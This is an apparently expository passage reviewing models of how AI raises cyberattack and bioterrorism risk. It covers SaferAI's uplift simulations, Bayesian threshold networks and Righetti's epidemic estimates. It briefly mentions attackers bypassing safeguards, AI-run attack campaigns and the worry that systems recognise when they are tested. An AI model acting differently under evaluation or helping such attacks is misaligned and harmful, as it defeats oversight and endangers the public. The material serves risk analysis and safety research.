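- Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the researchers rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.
- BountyBench has 47 tasks based on real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so an AI system ranked the tasks in four different ways and the researchers merged the rankings.

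Each factor in a model depends on one of these benchmarks, and the AI's ability level is the hardest task it can solve. This assumes that an AI able to solve a hard task can also solve all the easier ones, which is often false. On BountyBench, the best system the researchers knew of had found the flaws ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, and those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

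### What nine experts estimated

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware against a small firm, which had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates in each round. To limit the work, the researchers left out factors with a baseline probability of at least 85%, because AI could not raise those probabilities much.

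The study followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of the Delphi technique. The experts estimated each factor's value if attackers had full use of an AI system that could solve the tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two extremes. After making their first estimates alone, they discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and then gave a second and final set of estimates.

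In the workshop, some experts doubted that AI would bring in many new ransomware criminals, because the main barrier to entry was not technical. Newcomers usually need an established group to accept them, and one such group, LockBit, had asked for a one-bitcoin deposit. Other experts thought newcomers could work alone using old, publicly available ransomware. The experts also disagreed about how AI would affect the number of attacks. AI could save a group a lot of technical work, but the group might not want the attention that many more attacks would bring.

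These disagreements affected the quantities (actors, attempts and damage) much more than the probabilities, and they grew with the AI's assumed ability. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no obvious ceiling.

The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. It makes sense for an expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's to give a wide range of plausible values. The correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of their guesses from the group's average ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some answers were odd. One expert estimated a factor with AI at about a third of its baseline value, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability.

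### From estimates to a distribution

To combine the answers, the researchers fit a probability distribution to each estimate. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For quantities they use a variant called PERT, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b, and a mean of

(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If an expert thinks an attack would most likely cost $1 million but could cost anything from $0.2 million to $7.8 million, the mean is $2 million. It is twice the best guess because the range extends much further above the best guess than below it. Multiplying the best guesses together would therefore tend to understate the expected damage.

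Each run of a Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the damage. Using a single expert in each run preserves that person's general optimism or pessimism. Independent draws, like those in Martin and colleagues' model of Carlsmith's premises, would lose it.

The resulting distribution is easy to misread because it describes uncertainty about the *average* yearly damage. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage and otherwise causes none. An analyst could be certain that the expected damage is $1 billion a year, even though there would be no damage in 99 years out of 100. Being "90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion" therefore does not give the probability of a billion-dollar attack, which an analyst needs if the top event is an attack of that size.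 Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may prefer this probability and that rare, extreme losses need a separate model.

### Language models in place of experts

The survey was too slow and expensive to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to produce those estimates. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and had it answer as each in turn. It broke down each benchmark task, assessed how an AI able to solve the task could help an attacker, and checked its first estimate for overconfidence. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

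In the scenario that human experts had also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, however, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound, just as uplift does. If the estimates for actors, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. For the scenario as a whole, the human experts expected AI to increase damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much.

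The human results were also far more skewed. More than three quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below the mean, and a few very high estimates accounted for much of the expected damage.

The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the people did, perhaps only because all five were the same language model given different descriptions, so their opinions were not independent. They also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI. This contradicts the instructions, which said that an AI able to solve a harder task could also solve all the easier ones. The people were consistent on this point, but perhaps partly because they saw all the tasks side by side.

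This comparison shows that replacing people with a language model can change the answer by a factor of ten, and eight of the nine models depend on the language model alone. The comparison cannot show which group was right, because nobody knows the true uplift.

### Which risks rose

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI ability, one matching the best systems of late 2025 and one matching a system that solves every task in both benchmarks. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, so the direction of the changes is more useful than their size.

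With the AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It was generally higher still with an AI that solves everything. The researchers had picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help, which makes the rise in seven of the nine less striking.

Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase in the study. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so this increase has one of the weakest links to the scores meant to predict it.

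Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. One reason is that the simulated experts' estimates assumed the AI tools of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That effect seems unlikely to last, since skilled attackers can stop using a tool that gets in their way. The other reason is statistical. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. In the earlier example, the baseline cost of an attack had a best guess of $1 million and a mean of $2 million. If the estimate with AI had a best guess of $1.2 million and a range of $0.8 million to $1.6 million, its mean would also be $1.2 million. The best guess would have risen by 20%, but the mean would have fallen by 40%.

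AI also worked differently across scenarios. AI systems from late 2025 made attacks more likely to succeed in every scenario except data theft and espionage. Damage from data theft still rose because there were many more attacks. In the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

The paired scenarios showed no clear pattern by victim size. The number of ransomware groups attacking small firms rose, but the number attacking large firms hardly changed. Among electricity companies, large targets had a bigger increase in attackers than small ones but a smaller increase in successful attacks.

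### Dividing the increase among the factors

To find out what drove the change in each scenario, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A factor's apparent contribution depends on the order in which the factors change. Suppose that, in the invented case with $20 million of damage, AI raises the number of actors by half and triples the probability of success, so the damage rises to $90 million. If the number of actors changes first, it adds $10 million and the probability of success then adds $60 million. If the probability changes first, it adds $40 million and the number of actors then adds $30 million. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, which here is $20 million for the number of actors and $50 million for the probability of success.

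Murray and colleagues apply this to the logarithm of the damage. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the order stops mattering. If B is a factor's mean at baseline and U is its mean with AI, the factor's contribution is ln(U ÷ B). To get its share, they divide this by the sum of all four contributions, ignoring minus signs in the sum. Another invented case shows the result:

| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Share of the change |
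|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 150 | 25% |
| Attempts per actor | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Probability of success | 2% | 6% | 68% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $0.9 million | −7% |

The expected damage rises from $20 million to $81 million, mainly because attacks succeed more often.

No single factor was the main driver in all nine real models, and the number of attempts per actor was not the main driver in any of them. In the simulated experts' responses, attackers were limited by a lack of infrastructure and the risk of police noticing them. AI tended to help most with three steps of an attack: initial access, execution (running harmful code) and impact (doing damage, such as locking files). This varied a lot between scenarios.

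Shares like these can help governments and companies decide where to intervene. If most of the increase comes from new actors, a government might consider who can access the AI. If it comes from a higher probability of success, companies could strengthen defenses at the steps where AI helps attackers most. If it comes from greater damage, they could invest in faster recovery.

But a factor's share doesn't show how much acting on it would help. As with Carlsmith's premises, halving any one factor halves the total. In the table, attempts per actor contribute nothing to the increase, yet halving them would still cut the damage from $81 million to $40.5 million. The models don't estimate how far each factor could move or what that would cost. The shares also don't show the size of the change. Four factors have shares of 25% each whether they all rise by 1% or all triple.

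### Asking for the total directly

One critic of SaferAI's approach argued that it would be more accurate to skip the factors, tell cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI system, and ask them how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts would have much more information than two benchmark scores. They could also account for things the models leave out, such as governments intervening if losses became extreme, or companies using the same AI to find and fix their own security flaws.

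SaferAI's researchers answered that their experts had found narrow questions easier to think about, and that older research on eliciting probabilities favours breaking questions down. Someone who estimates the total directly has to combine all the factors in their head, and two people may give different totals because they imagined different attacks. A model with separate factors shows where they disagree. It also makes Shapley attribution possible.

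The critic did not accept that easier agreement was an advantage. If experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, the critic argued, they must disagree about how to combine the answers. The organisers then settle this most important dispute when they choose the formula. SaferAI replied that some experts disagree about totals only because they have different scenarios in mind, and that narrow questions remove this misunderstanding. The researchers admitted, however, that combining the narrow answers might introduce enough error to cancel the benefit.

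Murray and colleagues had already described part of this problem. Splitting a step into specific methods can leave out real routes that an expert would have considered when judging the step as a whole. Experts may also picture different methods for different parts, so the combined estimate does not describe any coherent attack.

The two methods would be easier to compare here than for Carlsmith's premises, because people can check some forecasts within a year, such as those of ransomware losses among small firms. SaferAI hopes to make this comparison but has lacked the time and money. For now, the case for using the models to compare defences is stronger than the case for using them to forecast total damage, because a direct estimate of the total wouldn't help anyone choose between defences.

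### Profits, defences and safeguards

The critic also objected that the factors affect one another. More criminals will attack if attacks become more profitable. Victims who lose a lot of money will improve their defences, and attackers will eventually run out of easy targets.

The models capture some of these links. The probability of each step depends on success at the step before, and the estimates for all the factors depend on the AI's ability. Experts can also consider profits when they estimate the number of actors. But the simulation does not connect the number of actors to the probability of success, and it holds defences fixed. Murray and colleagues justify fixed defences by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This argument is more convincing for the first few months after a new AI system appears than for later years.

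These reactions could greatly raise or lower the result. In the invented case where all four factors rose by half, the expected damage was $101 million, and the expected damage per attempt was 2.25 times its earlier level. If attackers' profits and the number of actors grew by the same factor, there would be 225 actors instead of 150, and about $152 million of damage. If defenders instead brought the probability of success back down to 2%, the damage would be about $68 million.

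Statistical tools called copulas can make factors rise and fall together in a simulation. SaferAI did not use them because experts would also have to estimate how strongly each pair of factors is linked, and poor estimates could do more harm than good. Jackson and colleagues, who include several SaferAI researchers, say that assuming factors are independent is rarely justified. One compromise would be to model only the links that seem most important, such as the one between profits and the number of actors. Even then, a copula would not show how attackers and defenders respond to each other over time.

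The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, either by bypassing its safeguards or by modifying an AI model that anyone can download. A developer therefore can't use the risk models as they stand to measure how much its safeguards help. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that attackers get this access as another factor. It should apply only to the uplift, because attackers can still operate without AI. If the probability were one in five in the same invented case, the expected damage would be the $20 million baseline plus a fifth of the $81 million increase, or about $36 million.

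### Keeping the models up to date

The two benchmarks are useful only while they can distinguish between AI systems. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 tasks its developer tried. If two systems solve every task, the risk models assign them the same risk even if one is far more capable. Any estimate for a system released in 2026 therefore needs new scores and, if those are close to the maximum, harder tests and another round of expert estimates.

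Jackson and colleagues report growing problems with benchmarks that AI systems have nearly mastered. Experts at their 2026 workshop also worried that a system might recognise when it is being tested, and that developers report results in ways that are hard to compare. They welcomed a move towards more realistic tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's "cyber ranges", simulated networks for an AI to attack. SaferAI is working on adding results from such ranges to its models, along with incident records and transcripts of what AI systems do during tests.

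A cyber range could be a better indicator than a set of separate puzzles because an AI has to carry out several steps of an attack in sequence. The result would be direct evidence of how likely the AI is to complete all the steps, so experts would have to guess less about each one. It would not measure how many criminals will use the AI or how much damage they will do, which are the quantities the experts disagreed about most.

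Data on real losses could eventually be used to check the models. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses barely change, something in the model is probably wrong. It might be hard to tell what, because the experts could have overestimated uplift, safeguards could have worked, or defenders could have responded. Estimates of losses also vary widely between sources.

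The baseline will also become harder to measure as attackers start to use AI routinely, because there will be fewer attacks without AI for comparison. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then be able to estimate uplift only through experiments that give some participants access to AI and others none.

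## A Bayesian network for deciding when cyber risk is intolerable

SaferAI's cyberattack models estimate how much damage AI adds, but a developer also has to decide how much risk is too much. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose that an organisation define the level of harm it considers intolerable and draw a Bayesian network of the variables that determine whether AI-enabled attacks exceed it. If the probability of exceeding that level became too high, the organisation would have to respond, for example by restricting who can use the AI system.

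### Problems with existing thresholds

Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks with thresholds for cyber risk. In the versions that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, most were capability thresholds, which limit what an AI system can do regardless of the harm that follows. Microsoft's, for example, referred to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill, and two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a system had met that threshold.

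Many companies also compare a new AI system with earlier ones instead of with what people can do without AI. Suppose each of five new systems adds 20% to the risk left by the one before. No single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.5.

A few companies did use numbers. Magic, an AI developer, set one limit at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI suggested a limit at a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks in a 2023 draft, but later dropped it. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Of these three, only xAI's figures measure harm. Jackson and colleagues found that cyber thresholds generally lacked explicit probabilities, so a company could not use them to tell how close it was to an intolerable risk.

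### From a threshold to a network

To build a network, analysts break the threshold into elements, such as the attacker's skill or how much of the attack AI automates. They then break each element into variables that someone can measure or estimate, and connect the variables.

The same network includes defences and safeguards, such as email filters, staff training, how quickly an organisation contains an attack, and how often an AI system refuses harmful requests. The SaferAI models, by contrast, hold defences fixed and give attackers unrestricted use of the AI.

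The last variable is the threshold, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Software calculates the probability of each state from the rest of the network, and recalculates it when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues want these probabilities to trigger specific responses, such as closer monitoring, extra safeguards or limits on deployment, but they do not set the trigger points. They think society must decide what "intolerable" means, because it cannot be determined statistically. But the public may have little influence over that decision, since companies and governments control most of the risk, and safety standards can take a long time to catch up with public opinion.

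The numbers come from tests of AI systems, incident records, threat reports and experts. Analysts can combine an expert's opinion with data by treating the opinion as a number of past cases. Suppose an expert thinks that a certain kind of attack succeeds 20% of the time, and the analysts count this opinion as 10 cases, 2 of them successful. If researchers then observe 40 attacks, of which 4 succeed, the combined estimate is 6 out of 50, or 12%. If the opinion had counted as 100 cases, the estimate would be about 17%.

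Jackson and colleagues suggest basing this weight on the expert's confidence. SaferAI's survey found that experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty, so this approach could give overconfident people too much influence.

### The phishing network

The published network is an illustrative model of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain information, money or access. It connects variables that help the attacker, such as "AI Linguistic Mastery", with defences such as "Technical Email Filtering". The final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

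Opening an email is an early step in an attack, and many opened emails cause no damage. The network would need further variables for what the attacker does next and how much harm this does to the victim before anyone could use it to judge whether a risk is intolerable. The sample threshold in the paper doesn't specify an amount of harm either. The network shows how attack and defence variables could fit together, but a developer could not use it to decide on a release.

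Some evidence for such a network already exists. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing emails had a click rate of 12%. If a filter blocked 90% of both kinds of email (an invented figure), the chance of a click would be 5.4% for the AI emails and 1.2% for the ordinary ones. If the filter blocked only 80% of the AI emails because they looked more genuine, their chance of a click would be 10.8%, nine times that of the ordinary emails. An arrow from the quality of the email to the success of the filter would represent this dependence.

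Attack counts are harder to use. An industry group recorded about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. That comparison starts more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so it does not measure AI's contribution. Security companies may also exaggerate threats to increase demand for their products. Jackson and colleagues conclude that there is no standard way to convert even AI test scores into probabilities.

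### Learning a fact and changing it

An invented example shows how a complete network would work. An organisation decides that the chance of AI-enabled attacks exceeding its harm limit in the next year must stay below 5%. That chance depends on how capable the AI system is and how strong the defences are:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | 10% | 3% |
| Low capability | 2% | 1% |

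Before any tests, the analysts think that capability is high with probability 0.6 and that defences are strong with probability 0.5, independently of each other. The overall chance of exceeding the limit is

0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.5%

Tests then show that capability is high. Only the first row of the table still applies, and the chance rises to 6.5%, which is above the threshold. If the organisation makes sure defences are strong, the chance falls to 3%.

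Real tests are less conclusive. Suppose a test gives a positive result for 90% of highly capable systems and 20% of less capable ones. After a positive result, the probability that the system is highly capable is 87%, and the chance of exceeding the limit is 5.9%. That chance is still above the level at which the organisation must act, but by a smaller margin.

The tests changed only what the analysts knew, since the system was just as capable before them, whereas strengthening the defences changes the actual situation. In this small network, learning that the defences are strong and making them strong both give a probability of 3%, because nothing in the network influences the defences. In a larger network, the two probabilities can be very different.

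Suppose the possible victims are hospitals, which are well funded or poorly funded with equal probability. Good funding makes strong defences more likely (80%, against 20% with poor funding), and it also pays for backups and spare staff that limit the harm from an attack. With a highly capable AI system, the chances of exceeding the limit are:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 2% | 1% |
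| Poorly funded | 12% | 11% |

If analysts learn that the hospitals have strong defences, they can infer that the hospitals are probably well funded. The chance of exceeding the limit is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%, as before. But if a government orders every hospital to install strong defences, the order does not change their funding, so the chance becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 11% = 6%, still above the threshold.

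To calculate the effect of an intervention, Pearl's method removes the arrows that lead into the variable being changed. Here it removes the arrow from funding to defences, because the government's order now determines the defences. Jackson and colleagues suggest that policymakers explore "what-if" questions by entering hypothetical states into the network. If the software treats such a state as ordinary evidence, it will return 3% instead of 6%, the correct figure for the policy.

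Analysts can also use a network to reason backwards from an outcome, which Jackson and colleagues recommend for finding the variables that could push risk over a threshold. If capability is high and the harm limit has been exceeded, the probability that defences were weak rises from 50% to 77%. The rise is the same with and without the funding variable, yet strengthening defences more than halves the risk in one case and barely lowers it in the other. Changing a variable that often accompanies a disaster may therefore do little to prevent one. Analysts could not tell which network is right from records of capability, defences and harm alone, so they would have to justify the arrows on other grounds.

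### Loops, large tables and scarce data

Jackson and colleagues note in their 2026 workshop report that a standard Bayesian network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who respond to each other, because it does not allow loops. Analysts can get around this by using separate variables for each period, so that attacks in one month influence defences in the next. They then have to estimate many more numbers to describe how strongly each period affects the following one.

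Each additional yes-or-no cause also doubles the size of a variable's probability table, so ten causes require 1,024 probabilities. If analysts group the causes into two intermediate variables with five causes each, they need only 68. This works only if the original causes affect the outcome entirely through the intermediate variables.

Even a modest table is hard to fill when AI-enabled attacks are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues note that researchers have used Bayesian networks despite scarce data, for example to model ship collisions and accidents that spread through chemical plants. They prefer these networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. But SaferAI's researchers ran their simulations largely on estimates from experts and a language model. A network would need similar estimates, so its advantages are that it can show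 how variables depend on each other and update them together.

### Scenario models and threshold networks

The workshop brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The report's authors include people who developed the SaferAI models and people who developed the threshold network. They describe the strengths of both without choosing a winner:

| | Scenario models | Threshold network |
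|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A particular attacker, target and type of attack | A level of intolerable risk |
| Main result | Expected yearly damage with and without AI | Probability of crossing the threshold |
| Defences | Fixed | Variables that can change |
| Progress so far | Nine models with estimates | An illustrative network for phishing |

The two approaches are compatible. For example, a scenario model's estimate of how often attackers get past an email filter could supply one of the probabilities in a threshold network. Combining them would let the scenario models represent changing defences and let the network use existing estimates.

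### Using several models

Many participants expected the field to need several models, partly because different decisions need different information. A model for deciding whether risk has crossed a threshold has to be accurate near that threshold, while a model for choosing between safeguards has to show how each one prevents harm.

Comparing several models of the same risk can also show which assumptions matter. Suppose two models estimate yearly damage at $1 billion and $10 billion, but both predict that faster software updates would prevent more damage than staff training. A government could reasonably prioritize the updates, but it still could not say whether damage exceeds a limit of $5 billion.

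Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted better, and Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI. No model has a record of successfully predicting AI catastrophes, so analysts would have to base the weights on judgement or on predictions of smaller events. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they all use the same benchmarks or the same experts' estimates.

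Participants also thought that many current models may underestimate total risk because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. An estimate from such a model is enough to show that risk is too high if it exceeds the limit, but an estimate below the limit does not show that the risk is acceptable, because the missing scenarios could bring the total above it. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates for threshold decisions, while lower-bound estimates may be good enough for ranking safeguards.

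Few models are currently available to combine. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* describes a model of self-spreading programs that damage data, like those behind the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017. Adding this model to SaferAI's nine scenarios would cover more of the total risk, but checking the results of those scenarios would require separate models of the same kind of attack.

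### Testing a model before a catastrophe

Analysts normally test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers compare flood models with records of floods. For an AI catastrophe, this would mean waiting for the event that the model is supposed to help prevent. Years without a catastrophe also provide little information. The probability of five such years in a row is 77% if the true risk is 5% a year, and 33% if it is 20% a year. The AI systems in use would also have changed completely over those five years.

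Analysts can do a sensitivity analysis without any outcome data by varying each input and seeing how much the result changes. In the first invented example, once tests have shown high capability, the figures for low capability no longer matter. The 10% figure for weak defences matters a great deal, because lowering it to 7% would reduce the overall chance from 6.5% to the 5% threshold, so experts should examine it most closely. Participants also suggested checking whether the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different people supply the estimates. Both checks can reveal a fragile conclusion, but a model that passes them can still be wrong.

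Partial validation tests one part of a model at a time. For example, if a trial measures how much access to AI helps novice hackers complete a challenge, researchers can compare the result with the model's estimate. They have to do this before adding the trial's data to the model, since data used to set an estimate cannot also test it. Like a cyber range, such a trial provides little evidence about the number of attackers or the damage they would do.

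In backtesting, analysts give a model only the information available at some past date and compare its predictions with later events. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two attack campaigns Anthropic reported in 2025 could serve as tests. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand payment. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

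Two events are too few to show whether a predicted probability should have been 10% or 30%. Frequent, smaller attacks would provide a better test, but participants noted that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI played a part. A model whose predictions were wrong by a factor of two might therefore look accurate when compared with one source and inaccurate when compared with another.

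Jackson and colleagues also propose checking a network's results against red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system cause harm. Because they recommend red-teaming as one source for filling in the network, the check is useful only if analysts reserve some red-teaming results for it. Specialists can also check whether the network omits important variables or contradicts what is known about how attacks unfold.

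### Who keeps the model current

Even a well-tested model can become outdated when a new AI system appears or defenders change their methods. Workshop participants recommended recording every assumption with its evidence, so analysts can see which estimates to revisit. They generally favoured updating a model after an important change, such as a new kind of attack, rather than only on a fixed schedule. They also worried that risk modellers and AI evaluators lack the resources to keep up.

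Some participants wanted AI developers to build the basic models, because developers know their systems best, and wanted independent evaluators to check and extend those models. Participants opposed letting the same organisation advise a developer and later audit it. They supported sharing general findings widely but sharing sensitive details of attacks only with trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for people who report a risk before a remedy exists.

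Independent checks are especially important when a model's result determines whether a developer may release its product. In the first invented example, a developer could lower the overall chance to 4.5%, below the threshold, by reducing the estimate for weak defences from 10% to 6%, without making anyone safer. An outside evaluator could detect this only with access to the estimate and the evidence behind it.

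## Estimating how AI changes the risk of bioterrorism

Analysts can count past cyberattacks, but no terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic, so a model of that harm has to take its numbers from events that only partly resemble it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents such a model. It estimates how much more likely an epidemic becomes when an AI system helps more novices make a virus in a laboratory. AI developers' own tests can show that a system gives this help, but not how much the help raises the risk of an epidemic.

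Righetti's top event is a "lone wolf" deliberately causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. A lone wolf here means one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Such people are among the least able attackers today, so AI could make the most difference to them. The model leaves out states, larger groups and biological agents that don't spread from person to person, and he thinks its results are best seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk. He and John Halstead ask the same question about tests of cyber capability in GovAI's model of computer worms.

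### Six factors behind the expected deaths

The formula for a year's expected deaths is

expected deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D

Working back from the deaths, D is the number an epidemic would kill, and E is the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic at all. R is the chance that a capable person tries in a given year. O is the chance that someone who can do the laboratory work also succeeds outside the laboratory, for example at avoiding the police. L is the chance of succeeding in the laboratory, and A is the number of people with enough money and education to be counted. Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups:

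| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Succeed in the laboratory (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Also succeed outside it (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Try in a given year (R) | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million |

The PhDs are in laboratory biology, and the science graduates have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The table uses the figures from Righetti's summary, but elsewhere he gives 26% and 50% for the graduates' success outside the laboratory. He does not explain the twofold difference.

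He sets E at 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%, and bases it largely on private conversations because the experts he surveyed split into two camps. He estimates D from natural pandemics, at an average of 2.5 million deaths. That average depends heavily on the deadliest epidemics. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill over 100 million people lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

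The factors are not independent, and Righetti manually adjusts for one of the dependencies. People who manage difficult laboratory work are probably more capable or determined than average, so he gives them a better chance of success outside the laboratory than the roughly 20% he would give novices in general.

Determination also affects L. Righetti expects 32% of the people who put in one month of effort to continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The median respondent in a survey he used gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. About 63% of the graduates' expected successes come from those who would keep going for at least a year. An AI system would change the total much only if it helped the people who give up earlier.

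Righetti's simulation estimates that 89,000 people could succeed today, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000. It estimates the annual probability of an epidemic at 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) and expected deaths at 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000).

The figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of the simulated results, which are very skewed. If they follow a lognormal distribution, as quantities like this often do, the mean is about four times as high, or roughly 8,000. As with Carlsmith's premises, the mean is the better figure for most decisions, so comparing the median with the cost of a safeguard will undervalue the safeguard.

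### Very few attacks to learn from

Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a review that Righetti cites, and five of them died in the anthrax letter attacks of 2001. None of the attacks caused an epidemic. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. Fifty years without an epidemic caused by terrorists would be 93% likely if the annual probability were 0.15%, and 61% likely if it were 1%. On this evidence alone, an analyst could reject only probabilities above about 6% a year, which is four times the top of Righetti's range.

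So Righetti looked at rarer intentions instead of completed attacks. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and a researcher who went through case studies judged that about two science graduates might have switched to an epidemic agent if they had been able to. This suggests about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Righetti also used plots against American presidents as a rough guide to how often people attempt something this extreme, which suggests 0.1. Estimates based on the number of people with relevant extremist beliefs go as low as 0.00002. Some survey answers were as high as 100, but he gave the survey little weight here because some of the answers seemed unreasonable to him.

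The public record probably misses many attempts, since the police do not have to publicise plots they stop. It contains roughly one ricin incident every three years in the United States, while some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use the toxin.

The record is still a partial check. Righetti multiplies R only by the number of people who would succeed, but the cases R is based on include people who would fail. If his rates hold for everyone in the three groups, they imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or around 80 in three decades. Most would come from people with no science degree, nearly all of whom would fail. Public databases contain far fewer attempts. Either most attempts go unnoticed, which is plausible when someone gives up after a month, or the rates for novices are too high. Intelligence agencies may be able to tell which explanation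 is right.

### From ten percentage points to a yearly risk

Righetti's main scenario assumes that, in a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points, and that a panel of security specialists rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. In the simulation, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05% (range 0.15% to 12.75%), and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 (range about 1,200 to 305,000).

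It would be easy to read this as the effect of the ten-point rise, but Righetti changes several other inputs too. He assumes that PhDs also benefit, that people without science degrees do, and that more people try once they think they can succeed. The separate effects can be calculated from his rounded inputs, which give slightly higher probabilities than his simulation:

| Changes, added one at a time | Annual probability of an epidemic |
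|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.17% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Twice as many graduates try | 1.0% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles to 40% | 1.1% |
| Others' laboratory success rises to 1%, and twice as many try | 1.4% |

The ten-point rise alone accounts for a third of the increase. This is consistent with Righetti's own check, in which raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year. The change in willingness matters because it multiplies the change in ability. If twice as many graduates tried without any help from AI, the probability would rise by only 0.04 percentage points, but after the rise in laboratory success the same doubling adds more than 0.4. Laboratory trials cannot measure willingness, so the most important input to the model after the trial result is a guess.

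The second test result, on attack plans, does not affect the calculation. Righetti assumes that AI would improve people's chances outside the laboratory, but that the people it makes newly capable would be less talented than those who succeed without it, and that these two effects roughly cancel.

Applying the trial's result to the model may also overstate AI's effect. The trial would run for three months, and Righetti adds its ten-percentage-point gain to a baseline success rate that already accounts for people giving up. He estimates that only 32% of those who put in a month would continue for three. If AI helped only those people, and by ten percentage points each, the graduates' average success rate would rise by about 3 points instead of 10, and the probability of an epidemic would reach 0.30% instead of 0.57%. The effect could be larger if people who persist for longer gain more, or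 if AI help keeps people from giving up.

In a further scenario, AI also helps to discover dangerous viruses. The probability rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000, mostly because Righetti assumes each epidemic would be four times as deadly.

He concludes that both scenarios meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. However, the main scenario's 12,000 extra deaths a year are an average, and any single epidemic in the model would count as severe harm, with or without AI. Judging whether the added risk is acceptable therefore also requires OpenAI to say what probability of severe harm it would tolerate.

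### What eleven reviewers thought

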